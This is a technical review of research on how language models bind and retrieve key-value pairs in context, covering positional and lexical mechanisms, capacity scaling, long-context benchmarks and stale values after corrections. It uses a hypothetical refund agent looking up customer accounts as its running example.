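Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how large the gap between the two can be. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten groups, on which it was right more than 98% of the time, and kept only the prompts it answered correctly. They then swapped the last-token vectors between pairs of prompts, in both directions, and linked two prompts if both answers matched the positional mechanism's predictions, which happened for only 24% of pairs.

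Next they searched for a large set of prompts in which nearly every pair had a link. This set consisted mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, and it left out most questions about the six groups in between. Geiger contributed to both studies and both used the same small model, so this is a more systematic replication rather than independent confirmation. But it shows that position can be a poor explanation of rows where the model still gives the right answer.

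### The formula, applied to the customer list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each row i a score (a logit):

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the rows that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its centre at i_P, so nearby rows also receive some of the score. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the row with the lexical pointer and 0 for every other row, which produces a single spike. The two spike weights, w_lex and w_ref, can differ from row to row. The width of the curve also depends on the row:

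σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ,

where n is the number of rows and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. This lets the curve be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, turns them into probabilities.

Suppose the shop's employee types "Refund Dana Osei". Osei is in row 4, between Becker and Fischer. The name comes before the number, so the example leaves out the reflexive term. With invented values of 10 for w_pos and 1.5 for σ, the curve adds 2.66 to the row at its centre, 2.13 to each of that row's neighbours and 1.09 to the rows two places away. The lexical spike is always on Osei.

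| Centre of the curve | Lexical weight | Becker's number | Osei's number | Fischer's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | 3 | 3% | 91% | 3% |
| Osei | 0.2 | 19% | 39% | 19% |
| Fischer | 3 | 1% | 84% | 7% |
| Fischer | 0.2 | 7% | 24% | 33% |

When the curve is centred on Osei, her number has the highest score however wide the curve is. A wide curve and a weak spike only move probability to other rows, mostly the nearest ones. That is harmless if the model always outputs the most likely answer. But many systems choose the output at random according to the probabilities, and in the second case they would pick one of Osei's two neighbours 38% of the time.

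For Fischer's number to become the most likely answer, the curve also has to be off centre by a row, and the lexical weight has to be below 0.53, the difference between 2.66 and 2.13. The formula takes the pointers as given, so it does not explain how a curve comes to be off centre. Lee and colleagues saw a trace of such a slip in one example from an ordinary run, where an attention head's order-based score gave some weight to one wrong box and its lexical score gave some to another.

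Position helps more at the top of the list. If σ is 0.5 for Moreno in row 1, his number gets over 99% of the probability even with a lexical weight of 0.2.

To fit the real weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three pointers in a 20-row list. They averaged the model's probabilities within each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the averages and kept the rest for validation and testing. They measured the fit by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have no outcomes in common.

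On the music task with Gemma-2-2B, the formula averaged 0.95. Position alone, which puts all the probability on a single row, scored 0.44. A uniform guess over the whole list did better, at roughly 0.5, because it puts some probability on every row the model might choose. With Qwen2.5-7B, position alone and the uniform guess scored about the same.

Removing parts of the formula shows what each contributes. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the bell curve with a spike lowered the similarity to about 0.85, so the blur is a real part of the model's behaviour. Without the lexical term, the similarity fell to 0.75 when the wanted item came last in its group, but stayed at 0.94 when the item came first. Without the reflexive term, the similarity was 0.92 for last items and 0.69 for first ones. We would expect this difference between first and last items because attention flows only one way.

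A similarity of 0.95 means that the formula's probabilities closely resemble the model's, including those of wrong answers. It does not mean that the model or the formula is right 95% of the time. Like Feng and Steinhardt's measure, the similarity score leaves out fabricated values.

The formula also simplifies the model by only adding the three terms. In the model, a lexical pointer close to the positional pointer became stronger and weakened the positional one, and a reflexive pointer suppressed a nearby lexical one.

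### Longer texts and newer designs

An agent's records are often scattered through e-mails and notes. To imitate this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to a total of 10,000 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, making the text ten times longer changed little. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional mechanism gained a little but became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, the positional mechanism carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the very first group, and more about the second half.

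The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use facts from the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near either end. This is plausible because a weak lexical pointer would leave the model dependent on position in the middle of the text, where positional information is least precise. But the experiment measured which mechanism determined the answer in one small model on one task. It did not show that the change in mechanisms causes the loss of accuracy.

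The balance between the mechanisms also depends on the model's design. The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use the standard design, which applies rotary position embedding in every layer. Some newer models use a mixed design, which varies the embedding between layers or omits it from some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of intervention on 22 models. Position had the largest share in all 13 models with the standard design, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine with a mixed design, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Position accounted for 65% of the answers that matched one of the three mechanisms in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4-2B.

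These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models of 665 million parameters trained with the same settings. In the mixed design, half the layers use position encoding and attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, while the other half attend to the whole text without it. The mixed design halved the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones, compared with the standard design. It also kept less information about order. A probe recovered an item's place in a list of 20 in 83% of cases for the mixed model and 95% for the standard model, but it recovered the object paired with the item 99% of the time in both.

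Their next test resembles an account lookup. They hid four entries in a long text, each pairing a key of four hyphenated words with a seven-digit number, and asked for the number for one key. The table shows accuracy in texts of about 16,000 tokens.

| Words that all four keys share | Standard design | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| One | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| Two | 84.6% | 57.4% |
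| Three | 70.8% | 52.6% |

These are ordinary errors, made without any intervention in the model's vectors. At 32,000 tokens, 82% to 94% of the mixed model's wrong answers were the number belonging to another key, as were 76% to 94% of the standard model's. Both models did worse when keys were similar, as expected if a lexical pointer partly matches several entries.

Enouen and Galhotra attribute the mixed model's larger losses to its greater reliance on the lexical mechanism. I put less weight on this explanation because an intermediate design, with the 128-token limit in half its layers but position encoding in all of them, also did worse than the standard one despite a similar balance of mechanisms. About half of its wrong answers at 32,000 tokens contained none of the four numbers, so it seems to have failed in a different way.

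The mixed design did much better than the standard one at returning several values at once. When the task was to return all the values of one key at 16,000 tokens, it scored 80.8%, against 35.0% for the standard design. An agent that must collect every order a customer has placed may therefore do better with the mixed design, even though that design is worse at choosing between two similar customers.

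### What errors to expect among similar records

The interventions suggest that a model sometimes returns the value from a neighbouring row, but errors made without intervention give this only mixed support. *Unable to Forget* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It studied texts that repeatedly change the value of the same key, and found that wrong answers tended to be values from just before the correct one when there were few changes, but from much earlier in the text when there were more.

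*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* reports that, in static lists, wrong answers came from a neighbouring row no more often than chance. In seven models, a pair's place in the list did help to predict whether the model would fail on it, with an AUROC between 0.593 and 0.843 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models did best on early pairs and showed no advantage for the last ones.

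That study is not directly comparable with *Mixing Mechanisms* because it put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last rows. It also tested whether models confuse entities with similar internal vectors. The competitor with the most similar vector supplied the wrong answer in 12% to 19% of failures, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the entities were different nouns, so the test did not cover keys that share words.

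There is better evidence that wrong values usually come from somewhere in the text. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined errors by 54 models on texts with changing values. Less than 1% of the errors were fabricated values, though in one condition about half of the errors gave no value at all. The right value can also remain in the model when its answer is wrong. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) could often still read the correct pairing from the model's vectors in such cases.

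For the shop, the following are therefore predictions, and none of these experiments used real customer records:

- **Similar names:** The model should confuse Alex Moreno with Alex Whitfield more often than with Priya Nair, because "Alex" partly matches both. This has the most direct support, from the test with shared words.
- **Rows in the middle:** In a long list, customers in the middle should be at greater risk than the first few. Whether the last rows are also safer may depend on how much text separates them from the request.
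- **Neighbouring rows:** When the lexical pointer is weak, the wrong number should come from a nearby row more often than from a distant one. This is the least certain of the predictions, given the errors in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*.

The order of the list may matter most when names are similar. In the shop's table, five rows separate Moreno's entry from Whitfield's, so position can help to distinguish them. Alphabetical order by first name would put them side by side. In the middle of a long list, these neighbours would have nearly the same position and partly the same name, so both pointers would lead towards the same wrong account. A developer could test this by giving a model the same customers in alphabetical and random order and comparing whose numbers it returns by mistake.

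## How many pairs can a model keep apart, and do larger models do better?

The shop's list has only eight customers, but an agent at a larger business may have to read hundreds of records at once. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* measures how recall falls as lists grow. The researchers gave open-weight models K entity-obligation pairs, then asked for the obligation of a randomly chosen entity. An answer counted as right if the correct obligation scored higher than every other one in the pool, so guessing from the whole pool would succeed 4% of the time.

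They summarise each model by K₅₀, the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's level with a single pair to chance. For a model that recalls a single pair 95% of the time, with chance at 4%, K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recall falls to 49.5%. They estimate K₅₀ by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results on lists of up to 64 pairs.

In models of up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew with the number of parameters, N:

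K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

Here c is a constant, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies K₅₀ by about 1.8. The fit has an R² of 0.73 and uses 11 models from four families. It excludes a twelfth model because its K₅₀ lay beyond the longest list. The area under the recall curve can be computed for all 12 models because it doesn't require a halfway point, and it also grew with model size.

The law can be far off for a single model. It gives a K₅₀ of roughly 14 for OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the measured value is 38. The researchers also found the law after looking at the data, and nobody has yet repeated the test with a prediction fixed in advance. Above all, the law comes from small models and may not describe current ones. It would give about 3,000 pairs for a trillion parameters, but such a model would be over 300 times larger than any in the fit.

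### Size or training recipe

The same researchers also report a wider sweep of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters. It uses a coarser measure, the smallest number of pairs tested at which recall is below the halfway point. They dropped one model that could hardly recall a single pair. The thresholds of the other 29 ran from 3 to 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test allowed. Two series of models show why size alone is a poor guide:

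| Pythia model | Threshold | Qwen2.5 model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 3 | 0.5 billion | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| 2.8 billion | 6 | 3 billion | 24 or more |
| 6.9 billion | 4 | 7 billion | 16 |
| 12 billion | 4 | | |

The largest Pythia model has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest but does about as badly. A threshold of 3 indicates almost no binding. A model that copied one of the listed obligations at random would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so it would fall below the halfway point by the third pair at the latest.

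The thresholds also vary with what the researchers call the training recipe, which covers data, architecture and everything else that changed between older and newer models. The median threshold was 3 for models with recipes from before 2023 and 16 for those with modern recipes. The researchers only compared existing models, so they do not claim that the recipe caused the difference. Exceptions include the modern OLMoE, which reached only 6, and the older OPT-6.7B, which reached 24. Later training to follow instructions made no difference in OLMo-2-7B, the one series they could check, which had a threshold of 16 at every stage.

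In the 11 small models, however, training recipe had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for size. This is only weak evidence against a recipe effect, because just three of the 11 models were modern. The two measures also disagree about individual models. OPT-1.3B has a K₅₀ of 38 but a sweep threshold of 10, even though the sweep threshold should be the first tested length beyond the halfway point. The GPT-2 models have a sweep threshold of 3, yet they recalled single pairs too poorly to qualify for the other test. Some of the disagreement about size and recipe may therefore come from the measurements. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that extra parameters help when the training is good, though not with every increase in size.

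A small network can also learn the task if it trains on nothing else. A transformer with about 5 million parameters learned to handle roughly 3.7 pairs (an interpolated figure). The formula gives 0.14 pairs for a network of that size, which is meaningless because a recall task must have at least one pair. But among the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs took four to six times as many training steps.

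### What a block of filler does

In an agent's context, a list rarely comes right before the request. To simulate this, the researchers put unrelated text between the pairs and the question. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models recalled between 27% and 96% of obligations. After 256 tokens of filler, less than a page of text, all eight recalled between 10% and 31%, including the models with the highest capacity. Copying one of the eight listed obligations at random would be correct 12.5% of the time.

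This could mean that filler reduces the number of pairs a model can keep apart, or that it makes any pair harder to recall. Recall of a single pair fell by about 14% in the median model, by only about 2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by more than half in Pythia-410M. That loss is enough to lower K₅₀. For example, if filler lowers a model's recall of one pair from 95% to 70%, recall starts much closer to the old halfway point of 49.5% and reaches it on a shorter list, even if each added pair reduces recall by no more than before.

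The measurements fit this explanation. When the researchers kept the original halfway point, filler roughly halved K₅₀ in the median model. When they recalculated the halfway point from the lowered starting level, K₅₀ hardly changed. Much of the apparent loss of capacity may therefore be a general loss of recall. Neither result shows whether the pairing had disappeared from the model's vectors or the model had failed to find it.

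### Why a halfway point is the wrong measure for tool use

A model working at its K₅₀ gets about half of its answers wrong, and nobody would let it pay refunds. A developer needs to know how many pairs it can handle at a much higher level of recall. The fitted curve gives an estimate:

r(K) = 1 / (1 + exp[β(log K − log K₅₀)])

Here r(K) is the share of single-pair recall, measured above chance, that remains with K pairs, and β is the steepness of the decline. Setting r(K) to the required share q and solving for K gives

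log K_q = log K₅₀ + (1/β) log((1 − q)/q).

Take an invented model with a K₅₀ of 16 and a β of 1.5. For q = 0.9, the last logarithm is log(1/9) = −2.197. Dividing by 1.5 gives −1.465, and exponentiating gives 0.231. Multiplying 16 by 0.231 gives about 3.7, so the model keeps 90% of its recall only up to about 3.7 pairs, less than half of the shop's list.

A second invented model, B, has twice the K₅₀ but a gentler slope:

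| Model | K₅₀ | β | Keeps 95% up to | Keeps 90% up to | Share kept with eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1.5 | 2.2 pairs | 3.7 pairs | 74% |
| B | 32 | 0.9 | 1.2 pairs | 2.8 pairs | 78% |

Model B has twice the K₅₀ of model A and is slightly better with eight pairs, but model A is better wherever high reliability matters. The researchers don't report such a reversal between real models, but it is a realistic possibility because the measured slopes ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 and models with a higher K₅₀ tended to have gentler slopes.

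The curve is not valid near a single pair. By definition, a model keeps 100% of its single-pair recall when the list has one pair, but the curve for model A gives 98.5%. For a target of 99%, the formula returns 0.75 pairs, a meaningless result. The fit therefore fails in the range that a payment tool needs, and only direct tests on short lists with many trials can measure recall there. Keeping 90% of single-pair recall also means being right less than 90% of the time, since a model that recalls a single pair 95% of the time would then be right in about 86% of cases.

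Many actions are correct only if several values are right. If a model gets the account number right 95% of the time and the amount right 95% of the time, both are right in between 90% and 95% of refunds, depending on how often the two errors occur together. Refunds for all eight customers require 16 values. If each value is right 99% of the time, the chance that the whole batch is right could be as low as 84%. To guarantee a 99% chance for the batch without knowing how the errors overlap, each value would have to be right about 99.94% of the time.

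### Associative recall and fixed-size memory

Pythia and Qwen2.5 both use full attention, which keeps vectors for every earlier token. Other architectures save computation by compressing the text into a fixed-size memory. Researchers often compare the two designs with multi-query associative recall, a task that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *ZeroS* (2026) defines it, the model reads keys, each followed directly by a value, and when a key reappears, the model must produce the value that followed it before. After "P 4 R 7 P", for example, the next token should be 4. Unlike the older form of the task, which had a single question at a fixed place, this one has many questions anywhere in the sequence, so the model must keep all the pairs available.

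Linear attention shows why a fixed memory limits recall. In its simplest form, the model multiplies each value vector v by its key vector k and adds the result to a running sum:

S = Σ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ

This is the same sum as in Smolensky's scheme, with keys as roles and values as fillers, and overlapping keys cause the same leakage between values. If key vectors have 16 entries, at most 16 can be at right angles to one another, so a seventeenth must overlap with at least one of the others. Full attention keeps the pairs separate instead of adding them together. It compares the question with each stored key and can put nearly all of its weight on the best match, but its memory grows with every token.

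Full attention does best in experiments. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) tested recall on sequences of 32 tokens and required about 99% accuracy. A full-attention transformer recalled all ten pairs, the largest number tested. Gated linear attention, which lets older content fade at a rate the network controls, recalled nine. A plain linear transformer recalled three, and Mamba, a recurrent design that updates a fixed-size state token by token, recalled one.

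The ranking of the fixed-memory designs is less certain. Mamba did no better when the researchers raised its state dimension from 16 to 64, so something other than storage, possibly training, probably limited its performance. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that careful tuning of the learning rate greatly improved recurrent models, whereas attention solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), plain linear attention did better than the gated versions in the harder settings, the reverse of the previous result, though the gated versions learned more slowly and gradually caught up. Full attention again solved every setting.

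*Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) reports that a compressed memory collapses at about 20 to 75 facts, and sooner when their keys are more similar. It contrasts this with a memory that stores each fact at its own exact address, so facts cannot interfere with one another. A database that looks up customers by account number works this way. But this helps only if the agent has the right account number, and a name like "Alex" may match several customers.

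### Competition between many similar records

Full attention removes the fixed limit on memory, but the right record must still outscore all the others. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyze this for a single step of attention. They assume that the right record's score has an upper limit and that the scores of N competitors vary randomly around a lower average, following a bell curve. The average competitor is harmless, but the highest-scoring one can outscore the right record, and its score tends to rise as N grows.

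Suppose each wrong record has a one in a thousand chance of scoring high enough to draw attention away from the right one, and the model always fails when that happens. With eight customers there are seven wrong records, so accuracy can be at most 0.999⁷, or 99.3%. The limit falls to 74% with 300 customers and 37% with 1,000.

A model can keep its accuracy steady as the list grows if the right record's lead grows too. Ghaffari and colleagues show that, for large N, the lead must grow at least in proportion to √(2 log N). Going from 300 competitors to a million raises this minimum by only a little over half, so a modest improvement in how sharply a model separates records could support far longer lists. N counts only the items that could plausibly compete, not every token, so filtering the records first helps, provided the filter rarely removes the right one.

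The theory assumes that competitors are independent, but two customers called Alex are not. In Enouen and Galhotra's test with confusable keys, described above, three close competitors were enough to lower accuracy sharply. Ghaffari and colleagues call their theorem a stress test and do not claim that it explains every failure.

Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. In one, they hid a fact in text from a novel, along with decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing, and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to find it. Its accuracy fell as the text grew. In a second experiment, on three models with the length held fixed, the most harmful decoys tested were those in the same format as the answer, which is the kind that makes up most of a customer list.

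### Long texts and current models

The best-known long-context test hides a single fact, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows most current models scoring above 98%, so the test no longer separates them, and Sabiá-4's developers moved on to harder tests. The test also measures little about binding, because no similar facts compete with the needle. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* points out that most long-context tests mix the difficulty of searching with the amount of text and do not isolate competition between related values.

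Multi-round coreference resolution, or MRCR, comes closer. Reid and colleagues introduced the task, and *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) traces several later benchmarks to it, including OpenAI's 2025 version. The model reads a long conversation in which a user requests many pieces of writing, some in nearly identical terms. In an example from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the conversation contains two formal letters about planning, and the model must reproduce the first, with a given random string in front. Harder versions contain four or eight such items.

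The table gives scores on test versions with eight similar items. The scores for OpenAI's test come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The scores for Google's test come from two Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* for the text of a million tokens and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) for the rest.

| Test | Length in tokens | Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
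| OpenAI MRCR v2 | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | September 2026 |
| OpenAI MRCR v2 | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | September 2026 |
| OpenAI MRCR v2 | 512,000–1 million | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | September 2026 |
| OpenAI MRCR v2 | 512,000–1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | September 2026 |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | 128,000 (average) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0% | August 2026 |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | 128,000 (average) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | August 2026 |
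| GDM-MRCR v2 | 128,000 (average) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | August 2026 |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | 128,000 (average) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% | August 2026 |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | 1 million | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% | July 2026 |

The two companies run their own versions of the test, so their scores aren't comparable. Google's scores at the two lengths should also be compared cautiously, because Google describes the 128,000-token figure as cumulative and the other as a result at the full million tokens only. Still, a drop from 91.8% to 54.0% is large, and two other models in the July comparison fell further, from 77.3% and 84.9% to about 26% each.

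GPT-6 Astra largely avoids that drop. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, a release-day blog post, suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long contexts. The scores support this for a small number of similar items. They also show that the early capacity results are a poor guide to the strongest models. Less than a page of filler reduced every small model's score in the eight-pair test to 31% or lower, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% with eight similar items in texts a thousand times longer than that filler.

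Neither company gives parameter counts alongside these scores, so it is unclear whether size explains the progress. The score rose from 91.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 97.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A larger network probably did not produce that gain, since Google DeepMind describes 3.7 Flash as based on 3.6 Flash, with algorithmic improvements to its reasoning.

MRCR also differs from looking up a customer. Its requests identify an item by kind and position, such as the first letter about planning, so the test depends heavily on counting. Moreno's refund depends on matching a name, and a database may hold hundreds of competing names rather than eight. MRCR also scores an answer by its similarity to the right text, so a nearly correct answer can earn nearly full marks, whereas swapping two digits in Moreno's account number sends the refund to Whitfield.

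## What happens when a pairing is changed later in the text?

Suppose the shop's agent has read the customer list, where Alex Moreno's account number is 40718. Twenty messages later, a colleague writes, "Correction: Alex Moreno's account number is 55902." When the employee types "Refund Alex Moreno," the text contains two numbers for that name. The model must now choose the later number as well as match a number to the name.

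The correction can't change the vectors the model has already computed at 40718, so a search for Moreno's number can still match them. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) measured how long an old value keeps affecting the answer. They gave eight open-weight models dialogues in which a user changes a request, and blocked attention to the mention of either the old value or the new one. Right after the change, the answer depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of the models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. By then the models may have been using later copies of the new value, which the test didn't block.

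A refund to 40718 would use a number that once belonged to Moreno, so it would not be a retrieval error in the sense used so far. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this error stale binding in *When Context Changes*. The old number would pass a schema check, just as another customer's number would.

### Old values compete with the new one

In Guo and colleagues' simplest test, a text assigns one new value after another to the same variable. Unrelated lines keep the texts the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when nothing was reassigned, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and none was fabricated. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters handled more reassignments but still made errors with 64 old values.

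A simplified model with one attention layer shows how old values can add up. Suppose the chance of copying a value equals the attention it gets. If the current value has score s and the k old values have scores s₁ to sₖ, then

P(current) = eˢ / (eˢ + Σ eˢʲ), where j runs from 1 to k.

Suppose the current value's attention score is 2 higher than that of every old value. The current value then gets 88% of the attention against one old value, 65% against four and 48% against eight. Each of the eight gets less than 7%, so a model that always chose the most likely value would still be right. Such a model fails only if an old value outscores the current one. Guo and colleagues did find that attention in Qwen2.5-7B leaned further towards old values when the answer was wrong, by 19.4 percentage points on average.

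The evidence conflicts on which old value models return when they fail to give the latest one. Guo and colleagues found that models mostly returned recent old values, and all seven of GPT-4o's wrong answers in one test were among the two most recent. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, wrong answers came mostly from early values when there were few updates, and all 39 models compared were better overall at recalling a key's first value than its latest. The results may differ because that study interleaved updates to 46 keys, while Guo and colleagues' test followed one variable.

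Mentioning the old value again can cause errors even when the text marks it as out of date. Guo and colleagues wrote 600 pairs of dialogues that included a note saying a value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Moving the note from far from the question to just before it raised the share of old values in Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case. With a small model, a reminder that 40718 is Moreno's old number could therefore make a refund to 40718 more likely.

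Telling the model to forget doesn't help much either. *Unable to Forget* tested an instruction to disregard all earlier values of a key, which raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Adding an invented exchange, in which a user asks for all the values and an assistant answers, worked much better. It made the earlier updates look like a finished task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

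### Combining several changes

Some changes, such as a corrected account number, replace the old value. Others, such as "Swap Moreno's refund with Becker's," depend on the earlier pairings. Kim and Schuster introduced the usual test of whether models can track such changes in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Early evaluations showed that pretrained transformers could do this to a limited extent, and later work found that training on code helped.

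Before their work on lookbacks, Prakash and colleagues studied the version of the task in which pairings don't change, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They traced the answer to a circuit, a set of attention heads that pass information to one another. The circuit retrieves the object by its position in the list, as a lookback does. Fine-tuning strengthened this existing circuit.

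This left open what a model does when the contents change. It might update the current state as it reads, so that the answer is ready before the question arrives, or it might keep the original pairings unchanged and work out the answer when asked.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for a current state with three kinds of probe, each trained separately for 100 possible objects. All three read the vector at the last token before the answer:

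- **Global probes** predict which box an object is in, or that it is in none.
- **Local probes** predict only whether the object is in the box the question asks about.
- **Mention probes** predict whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

If the model kept a full current state in that vector, the global probes should succeed. In CodeLlama-13B, their accuracy stayed below 30% on objects the text had mentioned, where guessing gives about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%, and the mention probes also did well. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues also probed the box labels inside each instruction, in case the model updated one box at a time, but found no reliable record of the labeled box's contents there.

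The local probes' accuracy overstates how well they work, because most objects are not in the box and a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. The models were also poor at the task in this format. CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right contents in at most 29% of cases, even when the researchers left out empty boxes, and Llama-3.1-70B in at most 56%. A model that tracked changes better might represent them differently.

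The model seems to combine the changes in parallel rather than apply them in order through the layers at the last token. If it applied them in order, probes for earlier states of the box should work best in earlier layers, but they didn't.

### Removal that ignores the box

The model handles a statement that an object is put in a box much as it handles the original description. The two use partly different attention heads, but they pass on the object's place through nearly the same directions in the vectors. For removal, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the removed object, and that the tag makes the object a less likely answer for every box. When they erased the tag at the object's token, the model named the object again, but erasing the corresponding information at the box label had no such effect.

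In the original task, no two boxes hold the same object, so removing an object from every box still gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that this shortcut would fail in three other cases and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Text | Question about | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
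| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. The larger model had almost no trouble with an object that returned. The second case is the most worrying for the shop because, if Becker were also due $35, cancelling Moreno's $35 refund might make a model omit Becker's too. Nobody has tested this on customer records.

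### Rebinding when the question arrives

Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a swap in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their text, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. Next comes an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and the question is what Box R contains.

In terms of binding IDs, R and the rabbit start with tag 0, S and the sock with tag 1, and T and the toy with tag 2. A model that updated its whole state at the swap would give R and the sock a common tag there. Oh and Demberg's alternative is that the tags stay as they are and the swap supplies a rule for reading them:

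ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2.

When the question mentions Box R, the model converts tag 0 into tag 1 and retrieves the sock, which has had tag 1 from the start.

Interchange interventions on 300 examples supported this second account. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes went through the swap instruction. Oh and Demberg then replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with one from a text with different pairings, which mainly affected the answer about one box. Replacing the vector at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all three boxes.

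They also searched for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Circuits of 40 to 83 heads recovered about 85% or more of the full model's accuracy in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

One group of heads in the circuit appears to match tags. When Oh and Demberg shifted these heads' queries in Gemma 2 9B from one tag to another, the heads' strongest attention moved to the other pair in 47% of cases. Shifting the keys instead moved it in 31%. Shifting both should restore the match, and it lowered the figure to 12%, close to the 6% for a random shift. The evidence was weaker in the other models. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the query moved attention in only 4% of cases, fewer than a random shift did, and in the Llama models, shifting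 both did not restore the match.

### Maintained or reconstructed?

The two studies agree that the models reconstruct the state when asked, and Oh and Demberg say so explicitly. They differ on how, partly because they studied different changes. Tang and colleagues describe tags that suppress removed objects, whereas Oh and Demberg describe a rule that redirects the lookup. The models do some of the work while reading, since the removal tag and the information about the swap are both present before the question. They seem to record individual changes as they read and combine them only at the end.

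An experiment by Guo and colleagues on Pythia-160M, a very small model, fits this account. In runs where the model had answered with an old value, they replaced the attention key at the new value with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came first. A model can therefore register a correction properly and still use the old value later.

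Both main studies used short texts and required models to answer immediately. Neither allowed a model to reason in writing, which would have let it record intermediate states and read them back.

### Reading a record, changing it and reading it again

An agent that reads Moreno's record, changes the account number and rereads the record has both versions of the record in its context, along with the call that made the change. A few such changes are probably not a serious problem for current frontier models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the current value in all 36 of Guo and colleagues' tests with 256 old values, while GPT-4o gave it in at most four.

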